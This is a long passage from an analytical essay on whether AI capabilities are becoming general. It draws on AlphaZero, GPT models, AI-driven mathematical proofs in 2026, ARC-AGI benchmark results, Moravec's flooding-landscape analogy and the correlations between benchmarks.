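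DeepMind's work between 2016 and 2018 is the best example. DeepMind first trained the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol four games to one on about 30 million positions from human games, and described the board to it using features chosen for Go. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used no human games. It started from random play with only the rules, and after three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. For AlphaZero, DeepMind removed the remaining tricks that worked only for Go, such as exploiting the board's symmetry, and ran the same learning method separately on three games.

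| Game | Time to overtake a leading program | Result of the later match |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours, against Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 2 hours, against Elmo | Won 91% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 30 hours, against the AlphaGo that beat Lee | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

The training times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. In its full nine hours of chess training, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself, far more than any human could play in a lifetime. Alexander named the ability to learn from much less practice as one of the main advantages people still had over AI.

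The three resulting players were all narrow, and none was getting closer to general intelligence. If anything was climbing, it was the researchers, who kept making the learning method more general. They did this mostly by removing Go knowledge, since each piece they removed was one less thing to replace for the next game.

In 2021 Alexander wrote that AlphaZero could not learn to invent rockets, because rocket design is not a board game that a program can play against itself while observing its mistakes. The method turned out to depend less on board games than on a clear way to tell success from failure. In 2024 DeepMind combined it with a language model to make AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The computer can determine whether a proof is valid, just as it can determine who has won a game of Go. AlphaProof solved three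 of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading mathematics contest for school students, and a second program solved a fourth.

So Mitchell and Alexander can both be right about Go. Beating Lee Sedol did not bring the Go program closer to general intelligence, but its method was later used for other games and then for proofs. Deep Blue had no such method, because its designers supplied most of its chess knowledge.

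### From GPT-3 to the Olympiad

GPT-3 blurs the distinction between a trained program and its learning method. OpenAI trained it on a huge collection of text to do one task, predicting the next word or piece of a word. Each error led to small adjustments in the 175 billion numbers that determine its output. Once it was trained, a user could show it three English words with their French translations, add a fourth English word, and usually get its translation. The numbers did not change as it did this, so it was picking up the task from the examples alone. The same trained program could also answer trivia questions, write essays and do a little arithmetic. DeepMind had to repeat the training for each game, but OpenAI did not have to repeat it for each task.

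GPT-3's arithmetic showed its limits. Given a few examples, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time, but it got only about 80% of three-digit sums right and fewer than 10% of five-digit ones. A pocket calculator, or a child who knows how to carry, adds five-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones. Someone judging the model in 2020 could reasonably have concluded that it had learned a shortcut and had little room to improve.

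OpenAI's later models kept the basic design and the training on text but added a great deal. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers. From 2024 it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. In July 2025 one of these models reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad without a calculator, search engine or other tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, the company's researchers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time per problem. The new model worked on problems for hours, compared with seconds for OpenAI's first reasoning model.

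Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a comparison by Noam Brown of OpenAI that bears on Mitchell's argument. Brown wrote that for games like Go and poker, researchers usually spend years on an AI that "masters one narrow domain and does little else". The Olympiad model was a general language model that wasn't built for the contest.

It is less clear how much credit GPT-3's method deserves. People who regard reinforcement learning as a refinement will see a single climb from GPT-3 to the Olympiad. Others could say that predicting text had reached its limit and that OpenAI got further by adding a second method. But GPT-3 was fairly clearly not a dead end like Deep Blue, since its successors built on it instead of starting again.

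### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a way to scale the grid that gives *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant, so the exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014, which is small, but an exponent of 1.014 eventually exceeds any exponent that keeps falling towards 1.

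Here too, OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. The proof used deep ideas from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers. Experts were surprised that those ideas were relevant to points on a plane.

Progress then became very fast. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra in fields from geometry to cryptography, found with about $2,000 of computing at the company's prices. OpenAI released the model in September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). That month OpenAI also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

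On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of these and solved special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

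One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that a certain function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, is zero only at some well-understood points and at points whose real part is exactly ½. Mathematicians had ruled out other zeros in the strip between 0 and 1 only within a thin sliver that narrows to nothing. OpenAI's model proved that the strip contains no zeros with real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8, which cleared a quarter of the strip.

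Six weeks later the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the whole hypothesis. Claude is a close relative of the GPT models rather than a descendant, since it is also a large language model and several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, as correct. Volunteers confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written proof checkers accepted every step.

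*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude's search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nobody has a readable version of the proof yet. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

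*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best overall measure. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved within six months during this wave of AI results, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. djbinder also checked whether AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples, which might suggest brute search. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

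### How much breadth the proofs show

Open problems largely avoid Mitchell's complaints about benchmarks. Their answers cannot have been in the training data, because nobody knew them. A shortcut that only correlates with correct answers also will not get past a proof checker, which rejects any invalid step, however plausible.

The results also show great breadth within mathematics. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). OpenAI's model used his favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, to solve two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". The chess-playing AlphaZero never managed this kind of transfer with shogi. The results also support one another, whereas a winning game of chess gives the next program much less to build on. Leech and colleagues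 note that four other papers in the October release cite the theorem about Riemann's function.

OpenAI argued in May that a model which can keep a long argument coherent and connect distant ideas should also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. That is plausible, but IBM said similar things about Watson, and mathematical proofs alone can't show whether it is true. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning as well as *Jeopardy!* suited Watson, because its problems are exact and a machine can check the answers. Few other kinds of work have both. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Writing a proof also doesn't require some human abilities, such as long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

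Practical value is a poor test of breadth here. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some to come once people understood the ideas. The same has been true of much human mathematics.

The GPT line differs from Watson mainly in that it was already broad before it solved any open problem, since the same kind of model could write essays, translate and program. It is harder to say how evenly its abilities have grown, and the later proofs are little help in judging that.

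### What success can tell a climber

A long run of successes feels like evidence of climbing a mountain rather than a tree. The strength of that evidence depends on how tall trees usually are. An example with invented numbers, which are not estimates about AI, can show this.

Suppose a man is climbing in thick fog and thinks it equally likely that he is in a tree or on a mountain. He gains his first few metres. He would have expected to do so in either case, so he learns nothing and the odds stay even. From then on, suppose that a fraction *q* of the remaining trees end at each stage, while the mountain always continues. The share of trees tall enough for *n* more stages is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and Bayes' rule gives

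probability of a mountain = 1 / (1 + (1 − *q*)ⁿ).

If half of the trees end at each stage, only one in 32 lasts five more stages, so five further successes raise the probability of a mountain to 32/33, or about 97%. If only a tenth end at each stage, 59% of trees last that long, and the same five successes raise the probability to only about 63%.

| Further successes | Half of trees end at each stage | A tenth end at each stage |
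|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 53% |
| 2 | 80% | 55% |
| 5 | 97% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 74% |

With the taller trees, the man would need 33 further successes to become as confident as five make him with the shorter ones. If he doesn't know which kind of tree grows here and gives each an even chance, five successes make him about 76% confident. They also rule out nearly all the short trees, so if he is in a tree after all, it is about 95% likely to be a tall one. Each new success is therefore weaker evidence than the early ones were.

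In AI too, two people can agree about every result since GPT-3 and still reach very different conclusions, because one thinks methods usually stop improving early and the other thinks they often keep improving for a long time first. Deep Blue and Watson, which sceptics cite as precedents, both stalled soon after their first success. The more typical that is of dead ends, the more the GPT line's continued progress suggests that it isn't one. Sceptics do better to argue that the GPT line has a limit, but a high one, though Deep Blue and Watson are then much less useful as precedents.

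A stage is informative only if a dead-end method would have had a real chance of failing there. The 32 famous problems count as fewer than 32 such stages, because a few closely related models solved many of them within months, and a method that can solve one is likely to solve others. Five-digit addition, the Olympiad and the first famous open problem were probably informative stages. The Riemann hypothesis was too, judging by the forecasts that Williams reports. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

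However, all four of these stages are in mathematics. They are strong evidence against a low ceiling there, but if the method has a separate ceiling for work that nobody can check, a system could pass all four without coming near it.

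## Towers beside a mountain: high scores on few tasks and competence on many

An AI system can perform very well in mathematics and still be competent at few other tasks. Piekniewski, an AI researcher, illustrates this with a landscape in which places are tasks and height is performance. In his picture, human intelligence is a mountain like the buttes of Monument Valley, tall and fairly flat on top, because people can do a huge number of tasks. Less intelligent animals are lower hills on different ground. AI systems are narrow, shaky towers, held together with cables and duct tape, that can rise above the mountain.

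Narrowness and shakiness are separate faults. A narrow tower covers few tasks, while a shaky one falls when a task it covers changes slightly. Deep Blue was extremely narrow, but it played chess reliably. BERT's high score collapsed when Niven and Kao removed the cues the model relied on.

The tower can represent a machine that beats every human at something and is still far from general intelligence, which the tree can't easily do because it has only one dimension. The tower is also a less pessimistic image, because a builder can widen it or put up more towers. Ray Kurzweil expected something like this in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicted that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow" as researchers combined methods. To check whether that is happening, we need a way to measure width.

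### Two systems and ten tasks

Suppose we test two systems on ten tasks and set the human level at 100 on each. System A scores 300 on three tasks and 20 on the other seven. System B scores 90 on all ten.

| Measure | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 104 | 90 | A |
| Lowest score | 20 | 90 | B |
| Tasks at human level (100 or more) | 3 | 0 | A |
| Tasks at nearly human level (90 or more) | 3 | 10 | B |
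| Mean, counting no score above 100 | 44 | 90 | B |

System A's scores form three towers, and System B's form a flat mountain slightly lower than the human one. Most people would probably call B more general, but A has a higher mean score and reaches human level on more tasks.

The mean favours A because A's surplus on three tasks makes up for its failures on seven. Capping scores at 100 prevents this. The AGI score from Hendrycks and colleagues similarly caps each component at ten points. Ranking by lowest score has a different weakness, because a single task decides the result. If B dropped to 10 on one task, it would rank below A, even though it would still beat A on at least six others.

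The mean also depends on how much each task counts. If *w* is the share of the weight on A's three strong tasks, A has the higher mean when

300*w* + 20(1 − *w*) > 90, that is, when *w* > 0.25.

With ten equal tasks, *w* is 0.3, so A is ahead. But suppose the three tasks are chess, shogi and Go, and the tester counts them as one task called "board games". There are now eight tasks, so *w* falls to 0.125 and A's mean drops from 104 to 55, even though neither system has changed.

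The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that any single scale of general intelligence has this problem. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and treat it as more general the wider the range of both. There are countless goals and environments, with no correct way to divide them up or weigh them. One formula might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, and an equally plausible formula might give a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that general intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark, unlike a mountain, where all hikers who reach the summit pass the three-quarter mark whichever path they take.

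They are right about A and B, but some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A third system that scored 95 on all ten tasks would beat B however we weighted them. Likewise, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten components that Hendrycks and colleagues tested and the same on the other three, so any formula that gives every component some weight ranks it higher. So we can often say that a new model has made progress in breadth, even if we can't say what fraction of the way it has come.

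### Chollet's alternative

In a 2019 definition that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, Chollet equates intelligence with how efficiently a learner acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to the new task. In Piekniewski's landscape, this means measuring how quickly a builder can put up a tower on empty ground rather than how high the tower is.

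Suppose two programs both score 90 on a new game, one after 50 moves and the other after 5,000. Chollet would call the first more intelligent, unless it had already practised on thousands of similar games. He has long doubted that deep learning is efficient in this sense. In his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes deep-learning models as big curves fitted to data and says they have difficulty adapting to new situations.

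In 2019 he published a test based on the definition, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic concepts, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowledge is little help. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest built around the test.

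The language model GPT-3 scored 0%, and four years later GPT-4o scored 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length, scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing power. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the contest, considers the invention of such reasoning systems as important as that of language models.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder grid puzzles, though at least two untrained members of the public solved each one. That year 1,455 teams entered the contest, and the best system scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and that three other teams also passed 85%.

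These contest systems are weaker evidence of generality than Chollet's definition might suggest, because people designed them for the puzzles. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87% on the public leaderboard. It runs several copies of an open-source language model that write and test programs to transform the grids, while a "refiner" inspects and revises their answers. Frieder credits the score to many complementary design choices rather than any single component. Another entrant trained a model from scratch with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while GPT-3 has about 2,300 times as many. The small model still scored 36% on the public leaderboard, but it is very unlikely to be good at much else. That makes it a tower, although Chollet chose the puzzles because he thought only a general system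 could do well on them.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder, an AI that finishes a level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1, where *h* is the number of actions needed by the second-best of ten first-time human players. An AI that takes twice as many actions as that person therefore scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

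Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls scandalous for a model so good at mathematics and programming. The same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks, but it couldn't complete games that beginners finish.

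OpenAI was puzzled too, and traced part of the problem to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to it. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed long histories so that they fitted into its working memory. No leading model had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

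ARC Prize now reports results for two kinds of harness. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes, while a "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

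*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) draws attention to the gap between scores with the standard harness and scores with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning, but its headline goes too far. Preserving reasoning doesn't supply any knowledge of how to play. Human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, while the standard harness is better for comparing companies. With either one, the best score rose from under 1% to over 60% in less than six months.

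According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand and planned with them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, was delighted by this, having argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world. He called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

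The test is less demanding than Chollet's definition in that it counts actions but not computation, and Astra's 99.9% score cost about $19,000. It also doesn't measure how much the model learned before the game began. ARC Prize publishes sample games, so developers can train models on that kind of game, although the test uses different games.

ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, which are the places in the landscape where AI is lowest. A very low score on a new ARC test is therefore a poor guide to a model's general level, and a later perfect score shows only that this gap has closed. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

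### Frozen skills

*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence"), a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a definition like Chollet's to argue that AGI is far away. Its main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. After imitating human games, AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself to match the top players. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game at least 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar did.

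AlphaStar also stopped learning once its training ended. Some leading players suspect that its win rate levelled off because the few players at that level met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. The author thinks AlphaStar would be favoured in a best-of-five match, but a person would be in a best-of-100 match spread over a month. On this view, a person who has a skill can adapt it when circumstances change, and an AI system that can't adapt doesn't really have the skill.

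The author put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than one in 1,000, partly because language models had supposedly never produced a correct new idea in any academic field. The author suggested that even a millionfold increase in data and computing power might not be enough for them to produce one. OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture six months later.

A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, as AlphaStar's did, but the model can still gain skills from what it observes, at least over the length of a game. Frieder's agent for ARC-AGI-3, for example, never trains on the games in the test. Instead, it tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and scripts it can reuse. It scored 76% on the public leaderboard.

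It is less clear how far this kind of learning can go. A *StarCraft* professional builds on years of experience, most of which she could never write down, while an agent that keeps notes has to find the right note and reread it. The post's argument is still fairly strong for skills that take people months of practice and leave little written record. The post gives the example of psychotherapy, where privacy keeps nearly all sessions out of the training data.

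### Blobs and stars

People now usually call the unevenness of AI "jaggedness". The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 study of management consultants who used AI, and Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School popularised it. A frontier is jagged if AI does well at one task and badly at another that people find about equally hard.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, from December 2025, compares two drawings of how AI's abilities might grow relative to ours. Both show human ability as a circle. The writer Tomas Pueyo drew AI as a lumpy blob inside the circle that grows in every direction until it covers it. The data scientist Colin Fraser drew AI as a spiky star whose spikes grow far beyond the circle as AI improves, while the gaps between them remain.

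The two drawings lead to different predictions about AI's weak spots. The essay favours the star, and its examples of deep gaps include ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Both gaps closed within a year, as Pueyo's drawing would suggest. However, both were famous and had large prizes attached, so they may not be typical. Developers give much less attention to gaps that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

Mitchell thinks that such gaps are common. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she points out that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, whereas an AI system may do one perfectly and fail the next. One of her examples is a problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. He has 190 in total, because the small ones still count. Adding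 irrelevant remarks like the one about size made all the models that Apple tested do substantially worse.

Mitchell also describes a network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. It relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often put one beside malignant lesions. To catch such shortcuts, she recommends the control experiments that psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain how they reached an answer either.

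The kiwi problem is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026, which are far better at mathematics than the ones Apple tested. Her advice about testing is more relevant to them. Changing the wording of a question, or taking away the ruler, tests whether the tower is shaky.

### What odd mistakes show

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep making bizarre mistakes, even if it becomes extremely capable. They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", because it works so differently that its strengths and weaknesses are unlikely to match ours. Image-recognition programs are their main example. Someone can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, and the program will give it a completely wrong label. Critics took this as proof that such programs don't understand what they are looking at.

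In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found a different explanation. The altered images contain real patterns that people can't see but the programs respond to consistently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions. People still see two equal lines as different lengths after measuring them, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

They conclude that neither a strange failure nor a brilliant result on one task shows whether a system has general intelligence. The point about brilliant results is a useful warning about IQ tests, on which language models already beat the average person. These tests may predict a person's other abilities, but they might not predict a machine's.

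A single mistake doesn't show that an AI system lacks general competence, but frequent mistakes can. If a system fails at one everyday task in a thousand, its failures are like the optical illusions that fool people, but if it fails at one in five, it lacks the breadth that the word "general" refers to, however strange or familiar the failures are. Sceptics who collect funny mistakes should therefore also count how often they happen.

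### Whether people are a mountain

Fraser's third drawing shows human ability as a spiky star too. People are very good at recognising faces and handling objects, but poor at probability and slow at arithmetic. If a bat drew the picture, it would put echolocation at the centre and might regard people as incompetent because they walk into walls in the dark.

Goldfeder and colleagues make the same point with Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is hard for computers and chess comparatively easy, while the reverse is true for people. They argue that evolution made people good at whatever their ancestors needed to survive. Human ability looks general to us partly because we chose the tasks we judge it by.

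The ten-task example has this bias. The human mountain is flat only because we set the human score at 100 on every task. If we instead give 100 to whoever does best on each task, people score 33 on the three tasks where System A excels and 100 on the other seven, while System A scores 100 on those three and 20 on the other seven. Both outlines are then jagged, though System A's gaps are deeper and more numerous.

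Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to outdo people at anything important they do, and can also do useful things people can't. Like Chollet, they would measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. Their goal avoids treating human ability as the limit, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important, so the problem of how to weight tasks returns.

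For many purposes, the range of human abilities is still the right standard for judging AI. Employers want to know whether AI can do jobs that people designed for people, and if a machine fails at a seventh of a job, an ability that humans lack, such as echolocation, does little to make up for it.

### A language model in a robot's body

Controlling a body would be a good test of whether the towers are widening, because it is so different from the text that language models learn from. Suppose a language model controlling a simulated humanoid robot attempts ten tasks ten times each, and succeeds in 60 of the 100 attempts.

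With so few attempts, luck alone could easily move the result by ten points either way. As with Systems A and B, the total would also not show how evenly the successes were spread across tasks. A score of 60 could come from a model that always succeeded at six tasks and never at the other four, which would be a set of towers, or from one that succeeded six times in ten at every task, which would be a low but level hill.

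The best AI now looks more like a mountain with a very uneven top than Piekniewski's image of a separate tower for each task, because a single line of models can prove theorems, write programs and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. It is far better than people in parts of mathematics but much weaker at paid freelance work, where the best agents still fail at most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

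It is less clear why the towers have widened. Developers may have found a method that improves performance on almost every task, or they may have trained their models on one kind of task after another until the towers touched. A general method should also raise performance on tasks that no developer has prepared for, whereas training on one kind of task at a time should leave performance on those tasks low until developers get to them.

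## Water rising over a landscape: the claim that all abilities improve together

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared computer performance to water slowly flooding a landscape, an analogy in which one cause improves AI at everything. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) labels the lowlands "arithmetic" and "rote memorization". Chess and theorem proving are foothills, and the high peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. The water began to cover the lowlands around 1950 and drove out human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 it had reached the foothills. Moravec expected it to cover the peaks in another fifty years and suggested building arks.

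Moravec's landscape reverses Piekniewski's picture, in which developers build towers in particular places. The water is level and the ground is uneven, so only the height of the ground determines which ability AI reaches next. AI can still look jagged, because level water covers low ground and leaves nearby high ground dry.

Moravec thought the water rose because researchers got faster computers. In computer vision, 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) was enough to track a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 10,000 MIPS to find objects in clutter. More power also made it practical for programs to learn. On 10-MIPS computers, programs that read print relied on hand-designed feature detectors. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Programs for handwriting and speech followed a similar path, so faster computers improved several abilities.

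He estimated in three steps how much power would match a human brain:

1. The retina makes about ten million detections of edges and motion a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS.

Moravec expected home computers to reach that level before 2030. A good gaming graphics card now performs about that many arithmetic operations a second, so he was roughly right about the hardware. But installing one isn't enough to give a robot human dexterity. Either his estimate of the computing power needed was too low, or computing power isn't enough by itself.

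Chess is an awkward case for Moravec's analogy. He wrote that from 1960 to 1990 most AI researchers had to make do with about 1 MIPS, while chess programmers got the largest machines because a winning program was good publicity. This supports his view that a lack of computing power was holding AI back, but it also means that computers mastered chess early partly because sponsors gave chess programs extra computing power. By his own figures, Deep Blue performed like a 3-million-MIPS machine at chess and like a machine of only about 1,000 MIPS at anything else, so its ability was narrow.

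### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's ordering comes from Moravec's paradox, which he set out in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but it was "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Mitchell quotes Minsky's version, "easy things are hard".

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Our ancestors had been evolving senses and movement for a billion years, and the brain now handles both so well that we don't notice the effort. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and on this view we find it difficult mainly because we are bad at it. Moravec estimated that a person does general calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, and that matching a retina would take 1,000 MIPS, over a billion times more. A computer far too slow to match our vision can therefore still beat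 us at arithmetic.

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks, such as noughts and crosses, are easy for both people and computers. Others, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices, are hard for both. AI researchers rarely discuss either kind, because the first is boring and the second seems hopeless. If we leave both out, the remaining tasks will all be easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse.

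The essay also casts doubt on the idea that reasoning is a separate skill that a machine could have without the older abilities beneath it. It suggests that AI is good at chess because a program can get immediate, accurate feedback on millions of games, whereas nobody can grade millions of legal arguments. If so, the height of the ground depends on the feedback available and has little to do with evolution.

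These are good objections to Moravec's map, but they don't refute his claim that all abilities improve together. A single cause could still be improving all of them, even if he was wrong about which are hardest for AI.

### Tegmark's version

The physicist Max Tegmark drew the landscape again for his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which Thompson (2023) quotes in *AI: The Great Flood*. In his drawing, elevation represents how difficult a task is for computers. In a TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark (2018) defined AGI as the point where the water covers everything, and advised his audience to avoid "careers at the waterfront".

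Tegmark's version is tidier than Moravec's but harder to test. Moravec had an independent reason to think walking was higher than chess, so his ranking could turn out to be wrong. If height in Tegmark's version simply means difficulty for AI, whichever ability AI masters next counts as lower than the remaining ones by definition.

Tegmark also added a critical sea level, at which machines become able to design AI. People make the water rise up to that level, but afterwards machines could do it, perhaps much faster. Even much faster progress wouldn't show whether AI resembles water or towers, since machines that are good at AI design could also build towers very quickly.

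### What level water predicts

We can test whether the water is level without knowing the map in advance. Suppose each model has a water level *w*, each benchmark has a height *h*, and a model's score depends only on the difference between them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* − *h*)).

A model scores 50% on a benchmark at its own level, more on benchmarks below that level and less on those above it. Here are two invented models, an old one at level 2 and a new one at level 3.

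| Benchmark | Height | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| Medium | 2 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Hard | 4 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |

The gains are very uneven, although the water rose by the same amount everywhere. The new model is still ahead on all three benchmarks, and under this formula it would be ahead on any others too. So if the water is level, a model that beats another on one benchmark should beat it on most others, allowing for some luck. If developers instead build each tower separately, a lead on one benchmark should be a poor predictor of results on the rest.

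The research group Epoch AI uses a similar idea for its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the results of models tested on more than one of them.

### What the scores show

Epoch AI has also measured how similarly benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If abilities in mathematics and coding developed separately, we would expect the correlation between categories to be much lower.

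Principal component analysis summarises all the correlations at once. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If every pair among *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, this sum captures a share of

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

The share is one twelfth, or about 8%, for twelve uncorrelated benchmarks and 100% for twelve perfectly correlated ones. Factor analysis is a similar method that models only the variation shared by the benchmarks.

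Several studies from 2026 find a very large share. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied factor analysis to standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and practical skill. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, included four benchmarks that imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Zhu collected 421 model configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately, but only 96 had scores on every benchmark.

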